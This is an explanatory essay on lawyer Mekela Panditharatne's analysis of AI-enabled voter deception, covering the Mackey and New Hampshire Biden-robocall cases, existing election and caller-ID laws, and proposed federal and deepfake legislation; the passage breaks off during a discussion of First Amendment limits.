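# Mekela Panditharatne on AI-enabled voter suppression and false voting information

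## Who is Mekela Panditharatne, and how does she think AI changes voter deception?

Mekela Panditharatne is a lawyer who has written about artificial intelligence and elections for the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. She holds a law degree from Yale. According to her Brennan Center biography, she worked on post-disaster governance in Puerto Rico at the Natural Resources Defense Council. She then moved to Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, where she represented Native American tribes against the Line 3 pipeline and the civil rights group NAACP in a suit over lead in water. She later joined the Brennan Center's Elections and Government Program as counsel, and was senior counsel by the time of *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), a report she wrote with Lawrence Norden and three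 other colleagues.

Her subject is voter suppression, meaning efforts to stop or discourage eligible people from voting, especially by deceit. She discusses how generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) affects it in five texts. She wrote the earliest, *How AI Puts Elections at Risk* (2023), with Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University; it dealt with disinformation in general and left voter suppression for later. In February 2024 she co-wrote *Multiple Threats Converge to Heighten Disinformation Risks to This Year's US Elections* for Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. It lists AI as one of five dangers, with political attacks on disinformation researchers, better organised election deniers, social media companies' cuts to moderation and renewed foreign interest in American elections. In April 2024 TIME published *The Huge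 Risks From AI In an Election Year*, an essay she wrote alone. Six days later, the Brennan Center published *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), a policy brief that is her fullest treatment of the subject. The co-written report of February 2025 covers AI in government as a whole, and one of its eight chapters is on voter suppression.

### Voter deception before AI

False voting information means false statements about when, where or how to vote, or about who may vote. In the Brennan Center brief, Panditharatne places it in a longer history of keeping minority citizens from voting. That history began with terror and restrictive election laws after Black Americans gained the formal right to vote, and deception has been part of it for at least 25 years. Deceivers first left flyers and other printed material where their intended victims would find them. Later they used robocalls,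 which are phone calls that are dialled automatically or use a recorded or artificial voice.

The lies told to voters have changed less than the means of delivering them. On the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary, robocalls told people that voting would take place a day later, so anyone who believed them would turn up too late to vote. In 2018 and 2020, operatives spread false claims online, aimed at Latino communities, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers were patrolling polling places. Unlike the robocalls, this rumour could keep away even citizens who knew when and where to vote, because they feared for themselves or a relative.

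Panditharatne draws on analyses by the Senate Intelligence Committee and Oxford University's Computational Propaganda Research Project, which found that Russian accounts tried to depress Black turnout through social media in 2016. Some posts stoked racial tension, some urged Black voters to follow voting procedures that did not exist, and some called on them to boycott the election. Only the invented procedures count as false voting information. (Douglass Mackey, an American influencer, also invented procedures when he told Black voters that they could vote online or by phone.) A call for a boycott is an opinion, even when the person posting it lies about who they are. Panditharatne puts all of this under vote suppression, which is reasonable as history, but showing that a boycott call worked takes different evidence from showing that false voting information did, because a boycott call has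 to change minds, while a false election date only has to be believed for a few hours.

### What AI adds

Panditharatne argues first that AI makes voter deception cheaper. In their 2023 Brennan Center analysis, she and Giansiracusa noted that state-affiliated organisations in Russia employed hundreds of people and had more than a million dollars a month to influence the 2016 US presidential election. They argued that with generative AI, a similar or much larger effort would take a fraction of the staff and less money. Her later brief adds a domestic example. The fake recording of President Joe Biden used in the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 reportedly cost one dollar and took less than twenty minutes to make.

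Cheap production allows scale, which in Panditharatne's account helps deceivers in ways beyond reaching more people. Mass duplicates, mistranslations and misused idioms often gave away earlier foreign operations. A language model can write the same lie in thousands of fluent versions, which moderators and readers are less likely to spot. Large numbers of posts can also push a falsehood about voting up social media recommendations, or create the impression that many people already believe it. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa add that elections are an easy target for such automation because election deniers repeat the same few stories every cycle, so the models' training data already contain plenty of examples to imitate.

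AI can also imitate trusted voices. A flyer of unknown origin invites some suspicion, but a phone call in the voice of a president or a county election official seems more credible because people trust that person. In the Just Security article, she and her co-authors single out the impersonation of election officials as a particular danger. The 2023 analysis also warns that real officials could lose the credibility they largely enjoy once enough fakes of them circulate. Election offices would then find it harder to correct false claims, because they depend on that credibility.

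In the brief's worst case, someone releases deepfakes on Election Day or just before it. These realistic but fabricated recordings or images show an emergency at a polling place, damaged voting machines or ballot drop boxes, or officials turning eligible voters away. An election office would then have hours to find the deepfakes, establish that they are false and reach the people who saw them.

In TIME, Panditharatne wrote that the technology behind chatbots lets hoaxers imitate an election website or invent a news site in seconds. The risk is greater because, as she notes in the brief, most election offices do not use a .gov address, which only verified government bodies can obtain. Without that address, voters have no simple way to tell a county's real site from a copy that lists the wrong polling hours.

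The most speculative part of her account concerns chatbots that adapt to each voter. A large language model, the technology behind them, can change its argument as the other person answers. Given time and data, she suggests, developers might train one to work out which argument suits a particular voter, or to guess the voter's mood from tone of voice. They might also use reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to improve a system over several campaigns of contact with the same person. She imagines these conversations taking place on encrypted messaging services, where the company running the service cannot easily see them, and compares the possible bond between voter and chatbot to the one that Replika, a companion chatbot, tries to build. She also notes that AI systems in 2024 read emotion crudely, and that at least one study had cast doubt on whether OpenAI's GPT-4 gained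 much from tailoring messages to individuals, though she expected both limits to recede.

Panditharatne also counts AI-assisted voter challenges as suppression, though they can succeed without deceiving any voter. In these challenges, private citizens formally claim that a registered voter is not eligible. She names a program called EagleAI as the tool for them.

Panditharatne argues that false messages can matter even if most people ignore most of what they see online, because "even a small effect multiplied by the millions could become meaningful." If a false message reaches two million people and keeps one in a thousand of them at home, 2,000 votes are lost, enough to decide a close local race. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on two million people seeing the message, and generative AI makes messages easier to produce without making people more likely to notice them. A robocaller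 with a list of phone numbers already has that reach, while an anonymous account with ten thousand well-written posts may have almost none.

In the brief, Panditharatne calls it unclear how much AI would change vote suppression in 2024, and she grants that there is limited evidence of past foreign operations altering American election results. She also writes that no one should expect AI to "magically transform" the persuasiveness of disinformation, because partisanship, motivated reasoning (the habit of accepting what suits one's own side) and access to reliable sources all shape what people believe. These factors do not protect voters equally against every kind of deceit. Partisanship makes a person hard to convert, but it is little help to a loyal Democrat who hears a wrong election date in what sounds like a Democratic president's voice. Checking a reliable source in time would be more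 useful to that voter.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

In February 2025, Panditharatne and colleagues concluded that the worst-case forecasts had not come true and that it would be a stretch to claim AI had transformed the 2024 elections. They did find that foreign adversaries had filled imitation news sites with what appeared to be AI-written stories, campaigns had put out misleading deepfakes, and activists had used AI to support voter suppression. They also said some uses might come to light only months or years later, and they expected the experiments of 2024 to become routine as the technology spread.

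Other observers had reached much the same view before the vote. *The Big Story* (2024), an October survey of the campaign by the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, noted that few deepfakes had had the impact people feared and that audiences treated most of them as memes. It cited Microsoft's threat analysts, who had found in August that many hostile actors were going back to simple edits, misdescribed footage and false use of trusted logos. This is a problem for the argument about cost. If the old methods are already cheap and work well enough, a cheaper way to make convincing fakes adds less than one might think. But sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and it is hard to know how much misuse those laws and the publicity around them deterred.

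Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, think the fears were overblown from the start. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they argue that mass persuasion is hard with any tool. People have limited attention and give most of it to sources they already know, so a larger supply of false content does not mean that more people see it. They also doubt that tailoring a message to the individual adds much to its effect. These points count heavily against the adaptive chatbot. They also weaken the multiplication argument, which was already weak in moving from messages produced to messages seen. They are weaker against phone calls that give a false election date, because the caller chooses who hears the message and does not have to change anyone's political attitudes.

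The midterms of November 2026 were a harder test because AI-generated content had become plentiful by then, at least in advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements, had identified 220 AI-generated ones by October, worth more than $137 million. The figure for the 2024 cycle was $50,000, as reported in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million and attributed 90 per cent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

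All that spending seems to have had little effect on opinion. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported on a party that relied on such ads and then suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. Election results are an imprecise measure of an ad's effect, because an ad can change some votes even if its sponsor loses. A proper test would compare similar voters who did and did not see the ad. Still, spending rose more than three thousandfold with no visible return, which fits Simon and Altay's view better than the more alarming passages of the brief. The tailoring that Panditharatne described may come later. In *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), a radio report, Javaid noted that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help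 them aim future ads at very specific audiences.

Her point about fluent foreign propaganda has held up better. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, on copy authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The stories did not have the clumsy English of 2016 propaganda. However, their publication does not show that they changed votes, and they were not instructions about how to vote.

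None of these figures measures deception about voting procedure. A project that tracks political advertising will not pick up a text message that sends one county's voters to the wrong address, and an analysis of who changed their mind will miss a supporter who meant to vote but came a day late. The evidence on procedural deception is indirect. Ahmed and his Brennan Center colleagues tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, with further tests in October. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves, and their safeguards against creating fake election images still had significant flaws. A crisis at a polling place is therefore easy to fake, though the tests cannot show how often anyone has done so.

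Much the same is true of copied websites. Check Point, a cybersecurity company, counted about 1,300 newly registered web addresses containing "election" in January 2026 and 2,957 containing "vote", according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Campaigns and civic groups also register such addresses, and the count does not separate them from impostors. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites an audit in which chatbots answered most questions about the time, place and manner of voting correctly about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, and a survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The chatbots' errors are accidental, so a low error rate does not show how many people set out to deceive voters.

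Such deception would probably be hardest to spot in local contests. The Atlantic Council warned in 2024 that down-ballot races might be less resilient because the national media pay them less attention. These are also the races in which the small effect Panditharatne describes would need to involve the fewest voters to matter.

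## Which existing laws did she identify, and how did they fare in court?

In her April 2024 Brennan Center brief, Panditharatne wrote that some people who deceive voters are held accountable under existing laws against voter intimidation and election interference, but many others escape because their intent is hard to prove or their message is ambiguous. She cited the federal conviction of Douglass Mackey as a success. She also pointed to federal limits on robocalls and to state laws in Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia. The brief opens with the New Hampshire robocall, which had by then led to an admission and a civil lawsuit but no criminal charge.

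### The conspiracy law and Douglass Mackey

Prosecutors charged Mackey under section 241 of the federal criminal code, which is more than 150 years old. It forbids two or more people to conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" anyone in the exercise of a right that the Constitution or federal law secures. The government must prove that the defendant knowingly agreed with someone else to do this, so a person who acts alone does not commit the offence.

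In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit describes what he did. Mackey had 51,000 Twitter followers under the name Ricky Vaughn. On November 1 and 2, 2016 (the brief wrongly places the episode in the 2020 election), he posted two images and reposted a third, all telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. One was in Spanish. About 5,000 people texted the number, and about 98 per cent of them received an automatic reply saying the ad did not come from the Clinton campaign. The prosecution offered no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting. The jurors first told the judge they could not agree, then convicted him in March 2023. The judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

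Panditharatne's brief citing Mackey's conviction came out eleven days after the appeal judges heard argument. On July 9, 2025, they reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal because the government had not proved that Mackey joined a conspiracy.

Prosecutors argued that the agreement took shape in the War Room, a private Twitter group whose members discussed how to make fake voting instructions convincing. Mackey belonged to the group, but no evidence showed that he had read those discussions. The group received more than 600 messages a day, and only twelve concerned the scheme. He had posted nothing there for two weeks. He had taken his two images from 4chan, a public message board where similar ones were circulating, and the user whose post he shared had not yet joined the War Room. His posts also did not follow the group's advice to say that only Clinton supporters could vote by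 text. The court thought it possible that he had acted with the group, but found no evidence that would let a jury choose that explanation over his having acted alone.

Section 241 still produced a guilty plea from another member of the group, known in court as Microchip, who testified for the prosecution. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the section covers lying about how to vote, so a future defendant can still argue that it does not. They also accepted that there was evidence Mackey himself meant to make people cast invalid votes. Panditharatne had named intent as the usual obstacle to holding deceivers to account, but in her own example the prosecution failed to prove an agreement.

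That obstacle may grow with AI. The court suggested that Congress might have confined the law to conspiracies because a group can carry out more complex crimes than one person. If Panditharatne is right that generative AI lets a few people do what once took hundreds, some of the most capable deceivers will act alone, and the law won't cover them.

### The laws of Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia

A deceptive practices law avoids this difficulty because it applies to a single speaker. Virginia's law (section 24.2-1005.1 of its code) makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give a registered voter false information with intent to impede the voter. It covers only certain subjects, chiefly the date, time and place of the election and the voter's precinct, polling place or registration status. A false claim that people can vote by text message is about the manner of voting, which the law does not clearly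 cover.

Minnesota's section 211B.075 is broader in subject but applies only in the 60 days before an election. The speaker must know that the information is materially false and must intend to prevent or impede someone from voting. The law allows criminal prosecution as well as civil suits by the attorney general, county attorneys and people injured by a violation. Injured people have a private right of action, meaning they can sue without waiting for the government.

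Under section 25-2415, Kansas treats spreading false information intended to keep people from voting as voter intimidation, a felony. Prosecutors must prove that intent, but the text does not separately require that the speaker knew the information was false. Panditharatne wanted to change the knowledge requirement in laws of this type, and Kansas's statute shows that legislators can write such a law without an explicit knowledge requirement.

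### The New Hampshire robocall

Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the robocall, said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, fined him in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the fullest account of what he did.

Kramer wrote the script himself. At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday, January 20, 2024, he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. By 10:13 the magician had sent back two recordings imitating President Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs software. Kramer paid him $150 through his father for the audio, which reportedly cost a dollar to make.

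In the recording, the fake Biden complained that Republicans were pushing Democratic and nonpartisan voters to take part in their primary, and called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of the real Biden. He told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. The message ended, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday."

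The script contains no wrong date or polling place. It also contains no outright statement that voting in the primary means losing the right to vote in November, though the advice to "save" a vote makes little sense without that claim. Panditharatne said this kind of ambiguity helps deceivers escape. The plainest lies were about who was speaking and who was calling.

Kramer also made the calls appear to come from the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign for voters to write in Biden's name. Biden was not on the ballot because he had favoured South Carolina as the first primary. The recording told people to ring Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. Kramer gave a company called Voice Broadcasting a list of likely Democratic voters, and by 7:12 on Sunday evening, two days before the primary, it had placed 9,581 calls.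 The number of people called is less certain, though Kramer told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000.

Some recipients could tell that the call was a scam. Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat, told the Associated Press that she recognised Biden's voice at once but soon realised that what he was saying made no sense. She did not suspect that the voice was artificial, and at first assumed that someone had taken Biden's words out of context. *What a bunch of malarkey* (Swenson and Weissert, 2024) also quotes Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who judged the recording a relatively low-quality fake.

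Kramer told the magician the calls could not be traced, and kept quiet for weeks. The magician went public on February 23, and three days later Kramer accepted responsibility. He said he had wanted to show the need for rules on AI, and told investigators he would not apologise to the people he had called.

### The criminal trial

New Hampshire had a law that seemed to fit the case well, which makes it a crime to knowingly try to stop or discourage someone from voting or registering by deceptive or misleading means. Unlike Virginia's law, it isn't limited to listed subjects, and because an attempt is enough, prosecutors don't have to find anyone who was kept from voting. A second law makes it a misdemeanour to falsely claim to be a candidate when placing a phone call. According to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President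 Biden Robocalls* (2024), a grand jury indicted Kramer in May 2024 on 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for every voter named in the indictment.

Kramer testified in his own defence in June 2025. He admitted arranging the calls, but a Belknap County jury acquitted him of every charge, New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His lawyers had argued that the primary was meaningless because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, according to WMUR's *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025).

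Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can say whether that argument persuaded them, but the facts left room for doubt on both charges. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that prosecutors alleged the message suggested a primary voter could not vote again in November, but a juror could hear it as bad tactical advice. Biden was running for president but had not entered this primary. The acquittal weakens the law less than the Mackey ruling because it binds no other court, and another jury could convict on similar facts.

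### The caller ID penalties

The largest penalty came under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which is not an election law. It forbids anyone to knowingly cause false caller information to be sent with the intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC found that Kramer had meant to defraud voters of their chance to vote in the primary, and to harm both them and Sullivan, who got repeated calls from confused recipients during dinner. Because the law depends on the caller's intent, it did not matter whether anyone had believed the message.

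In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It checked a sample of 3,000 calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled it because the conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. Kramer never answered the charges. The agency fined him over the false number, so the law it used would not have applied if he had made the same calls from his own number, however good the imitation of Biden. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the agency did not accuse him of breaking the limits on robocalls in the federal phone law that Panditharatne discusses.

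The case against Lingo Telecom, which carried some of the calls, had even less to do with voter deception. Phone companies must attach a rating to each call showing how far they can vouch for the caller's number. Lingo gave 3,978 of Kramer's calls the highest rating. It relied on a general assurance from its customer, Life Corporation, and on sixteen years of dealings with the company, without otherwise checking whether the caller had a right to Sullivan's number. The FCC first proposed a $2 million penalty. Under the FCC's *Order* (2024), issued that August, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and tighten its checks, and admitted only the facts about its ratings.

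Officials said after Kramer's acquittal that his $6 million fine still stood, but that may mean little because the FCC cannot collect it on its own authority. The Supreme Court later held in *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on June 4, 2026, by eight votes to one, that such fines do not violate the right to a jury trial because they are not binding by themselves. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement* (2026) explains that if the person does not pay voluntarily, the Justice Department must sue and win in a federal court, where the defendant can have a jury.

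### The League of Women Voters' suit

The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation that works on voting rights, sued in March 2024 without waiting for the government. Its national and New Hampshire branches, joined by three voters who had received the call, sued Kramer, Lingo, Life Corporation and, later, Voice Broadcasting. The plaintiffs' main claim rested on section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids anyone to intimidate, threaten or coerce a person, or attempt to, for voting or trying to vote.

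The League argued that the robocall was intimidation, although the fake Biden was friendly and made no explicit threat. It said the message contained an implied threat that people who voted on Tuesday would harm their vote in November. The federal court in New Hampshire accepted that this could count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce, and allowed the claim to proceed. The three voters had all recognised the call as a fake and voted, but they could still sue because the law covers attempts.

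The plaintiffs also sued under the robocall limits, which the FCC had not relied on. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids calls to a home line with an artificial or recorded voice unless the recipient has agreed or an exemption applies. A plaintiff does not have to prove intent to deceive. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can claim $500, and a court may triple the sum if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. The remaining claims relied on two state laws. One requires recorded political messages to say who is behind them and who paid, and the other forbids callers to knowingly misrepresent where a political call comes from.

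Lingo reached an agreement with the plaintiffs in March 2025. Two months later, the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025) announced a settlement in which Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" and promised a plan to prevent such messages. Kramer never appeared in court, so a magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire took the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and found him liable on all four counts. His acquittal did not protect him because the civil claims rested on different laws and the plaintiffs only had to show that their claims were more likely true than not.

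Each voter was to receive $7,500, triple the sum of $500 under the federal phone law and $1,000 under each state law. The magistrate judge also recommended a permanent nationwide order barring Kramer from running deceptive and coercive robocall campaigns that make voters afraid or reluctant to vote, from using automatic dialling to send faked recordings of people in election calls without their consent, and from falsifying caller ID on such calls. She rejected the League's request for a general command to obey the laws in question, because an order must state exactly what it forbids. Nobody objected, and a district judge approved the recommendations on November 20 in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025).

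The League's description of the result as a critical precedent seems too strong, because no one argued Kramer's side at the end and the magistrate judge expressly assumed, without deciding, that private plaintiffs can sue under section 11(b). A federal court in Washington state has said that they can, and one in Alabama has said that they cannot. If private plaintiffs cannot sue, enforcement falls to the Justice Department, which took part in the New Hampshire case only by filing a statement of interest.

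### What remains of her claim

The Mackey conviction can no longer support Panditharatne's statement that existing law sometimes holds people who deceive voters to account. The New Hampshire case, unresolved when she wrote, is now better evidence. Kramer owes three voters a total of $22,500 and risks being held in contempt of court if he repeats the conduct, and a phone company agreed to pay $1 million.

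Most of this depended on his using the telephone. If he had posted the same recording on social media, there would have been no caller ID to falsify and no recorded call to a home line, and the two state laws on political calls would not have applied. That would have left only the laws on voting itself, which had a weaker record. The prosecution under New Hampshire's voter suppression law ended in an acquittal, and the Voting Rights Act claim succeeded against a defendant who did not appear in court. Panditharatne was right that many deceivers would escape existing laws, and the gap looks wider than she suggested, since even a man who publicly admitted the scheme avoided criminal punishment.

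The judgment also came 22 months after the primary. The official response that could still help voters was a press notice that the attorney general's office issued on January 22, 2024, the day before the vote. That notice, the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), told people to disregard the message and said they could vote both in the primary and in November.

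## Where do deceptive practices laws fall short, and how would she amend them?

Panditharatne sees two gaps in deceptive practices laws, which punish people for knowingly spreading false voting information to keep others from voting. The laws may not cover someone who builds an AI tool to deceive voters but does not know every false statement it makes. They also may not cover a faked scene, such as a video of a fire at a polling place, because it can frighten voters away without stating anything about when or where to vote.

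### What a developer has to know

Under most of these laws, a person is liable only if they knew the statement was false. Panditharatne and colleagues accept that this requirement "makes good sense in most contexts", but they think it gives malicious AI developers an excuse. A developer can make a model deceive voters by training it on baseless election claims. The model then writes new answers for each user, which the developer may never see.

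She has proposed two ways to close this gap. In the Brennan Center brief of April 2024, she wrote that the laws should expressly cover people who develop AI tools and intentionally distribute them, and that it should be enough for a developer to know the tool is designed to produce false claims. In the February 2025 report, she and her colleagues proposed basing liability on intent. A developer who designed and distributed a tool to suppress votes would be liable if it spread falsehoods about voting, even if nobody could prove the developer knew a particular claim was false.

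Suppose a developer wants fewer people in one city to vote. He gathers thousands of false posts about elections, trains a chatbot on them and offers it to the public as a local voting guide. In October the chatbot tells a woman that she could be arrested at the polls over unpaid parking tickets, and she stays home. The developer did not write that sentence or see the conversation.

Under the existing rule he has a good defence. He meant to stop people voting, but a prosecutor must also prove that he knew this statement was false. If the parking-ticket claim was among the posts he collected, the prosecutor can argue that he knew what the chatbot would tell people, but that argument is much weaker if the chatbot made the claim up. Under the 2024 proposal he is liable because he knows what he designed the tool to do, and his choice of training data is strong evidence of that. He is also liable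 under the 2025 proposal because he built and released the chatbot to suppress votes.

The proposals differ if the developer believes the posts. Suppose he sincerely thinks the police make such arrests and wants to use that to scare people away from voting. He would not be liable under the 2024 proposal, because he does not know that his tool is designed to produce false claims, but he would be liable under the 2025 one. A researcher who builds a generator of false voting claims to test detection software knows what her tool is for but does not want to keep anyone from voting. She could be liable under the 2024 proposal if legislators made knowledge of the tool's design the whole test. Panditharatne probably did not mean that, since she was writing about people who set out to deceive voters and proposed changing only the knowledge requirement. The 2025 wording makes it clear that the researcher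 would not be liable.

Neither proposal covers a company whose ordinary chatbot gives out a wrong election date through carelessness. For such cases, Panditharatne and her colleagues separately recommend requiring AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent certain foreseeable harms to voters and elections.

### The proposed federal act

Barack Obama first proposed the federal Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act as a senator, according to Representative McClellan's office (2025). Panditharatne and her colleagues cited a later version, the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act of 2021* (2021), which had no separate rule for AI in its civil ban on false statements. She called the bill well tailored but wanted Congress to amend it before passing it. Its supporters also included it in the Freedom to Vote Act, a broader election bill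 that she backed.

The current version is the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act of 2025* (2025). In the 60 days before a federal election, it would ban people from spreading information they know to be materially false in order to impede or prevent someone from voting. The ban covers false information about the time, place or manner of the election, or about who may vote, including any legal penalties for voting. The parking-ticket lie would qualify, and the sponsors cite flyers that spread it in mostly Black neighbourhoods in 2008.

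A new clause forbids a person to use an AI system to produce information on these subjects if they intend both to produce false information and to keep someone from voting. The person need not know that each statement is false, which is the change Panditharatne wanted. The Brennan Center endorsed the bill, according to Senator Alsobrooks's office (2025). But the clause covers people who use a system, while Panditharatne was concerned with those who design and distribute one. The developer of the imaginary voting guide could argue that the people who typed in the questions were the ones using it, and that he had finished his own work long before the 60 days began.

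The AI clause also appears only in the civil part of the bill, so breaking it would not be a crime. The new criminal offence of making false statements covers the time and place of an election but, unlike the civil ban, not the manner of voting. This is odd because the sponsors cite the reversal of Douglass Mackey's conviction as a reason to punish deceivers who act alone, and Mackey's lie, that people could vote by text message, was about the manner of voting. Prosecutors would have to present it as a lie about the place, or use a separate offence of corruptly hindering someone from voting. Each offence carries at most a year in prison.

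The bill would give people harmed by a violation a clear right to sue, whereas courts disagree about whether private plaintiffs can sue under section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act. They could seek only preventive relief, such as an order to stop the messages, and their lawyers' fees, not damages like those awarded to the three New Hampshire voters.

The bill would also require the US Attorney General to publish accurate information after receiving a credible report of false voting information that state and local officials had not done enough to correct. As far as practicable, the correction should reach the people who received the false information, and it must not favour any candidate or party. The Attorney General would set the deadlines, taking into account how many days remained before the election.

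Congress has not voted on any of this. The legislation tracker LegiScan lists 35 sponsors for the House version (*US HB4894*, 2025) and nine for the Senate version (*US SB2912*, 2025), all Democrats. In late August 2026 both bills were still with the judiciary committees that had received them a year earlier. They will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control the House and hold 56 Senate seats, but election bills need 60 votes to overcome a Republican filibuster, according to News From The States' *Voting rights, anti-gerrymandering bills on Dem speaker-to-be's to-do list* (2026). In July 2026 two Democrats also reintroduced a different kind of bill, which would ban deceptive AI-generated campaign advertising, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026).

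### A ban on faked scenes

Even a well-drafted law against false statements might not cover a convincing fake image or video. A fabricated video of a flooded polling place, for example, does not give a wrong address or closing time. A prosecutor could argue that it conveys false information about the place or manner of voting, but the defence could answer that it contains no statement about either.

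Panditharatne and colleagues therefore want a separate ban on deepfakes that suppress votes. It would apply to digitally created or altered images, audio and video that falsely depict one of three things:

- damage to voting machines, ballots, drop boxes or other voting equipment, or defects, vulnerabilities or obstacles to using it
- obstacles to reaching or using a polling place, including invented emergencies
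- an election officer or worker preventing or hindering someone from voting

The ban would cover the 60 days before an election. It would apply only to people who knowingly distributed the material with the intent to prevent, impede or deter someone from voting, so a voter who believed fake material about a fire and forwarded it to warn her neighbours would not break it. Federal and state authorities could enforce the ban, and affected voters and groups that help voters could sue under a private right of action. State and federal attorneys general would also have to correct the false information if election officials had not been able to do so adequately.

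The duty to correct is probably the most useful part in the last days before an election, because an attorney general can announce that a polling place is open without knowing who made a fake video about it. Hayden Goldberg describes the problem with lawsuits in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details* (2025). A plaintiff who wants a quick court order has to ask for it before the two sides exchange evidence, but waiting for the evidence means that more voters see the fake. This would be especially difficult under Panditharatne's ban, because the plaintiff would need evidence of what the distributor intended.

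The ban would not reach every fake about election administration, because a fake can attack the result without being meant to keep anyone from voting. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that during California's June 2026 primary, someone used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting to support claims of fraud. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, cite the episode and write that election officials now worry more about such fake evidence than about fake candidate ads. Panditharatne and her colleagues suggest that policymakers consider a separate, narrow ban on content meant to cast false doubt on the legitimacy of elections.

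### Applied to the New Hampshire call

The robocall in President Biden's voice, the best-known case, is hard for both remedies to cover. It told Democrats to save their vote for November without giving a wrong date, and it depicted no broken machine, closed polling place or obstructive official. Her deepfake ban, as worded in 2025, would not cover it. Her looser wording in the Brennan Center brief proposed to restrict synthetic content spread to deter voters, "including" the faked scenes, and a court could read that to cover a fake president telling people to stay at home. She and her colleagues made the ban more precise by turning the examples into a fixed list, but that list excludes the robocall.

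The federal act would fit the call only a little better. The ban on false statements would apply if a court accepted that "save your vote" implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. That would be a false statement about eligibility, but the New Hampshire prosecution was open to doubt on whether the phrase implied it. The AI clause covers only the same subjects. Steve Kramer could also point out that he paid a magician to make the recording and did not use the AI system himself.

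The U.S. Senate bill's most promising provision for this case would forbid anyone to intentionally hinder, interfere with or prevent another person from voting. It does not require a false statement, so the script's ambiguity would matter less. But it does not mention attempts, and the three voters who sued Kramer all recognised the fake and voted, so he could argue that he hindered none of them. His lawyers also argued that an unsanctioned primary was meaningless. The bill would weaken that argument because it covers any primary held even partly to nominate a presidential candidate.

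A fourth category in the deepfake ban could address the call directly by covering fakes of a candidate or election official telling people not to vote, made or spread with intent to keep them from voting. Advice to skip an election is normally an opinion anyone may express, so this category would bring the ban closer to restricting political argument, and the impersonation would have to justify it.

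### The free speech objection

The First Amendment protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. A statement did not lose its protection just because it was false. When a law restricts political speech because of its content, courts generally ask whether the government has a compelling reason and whether the law is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts no more speech than necessary.

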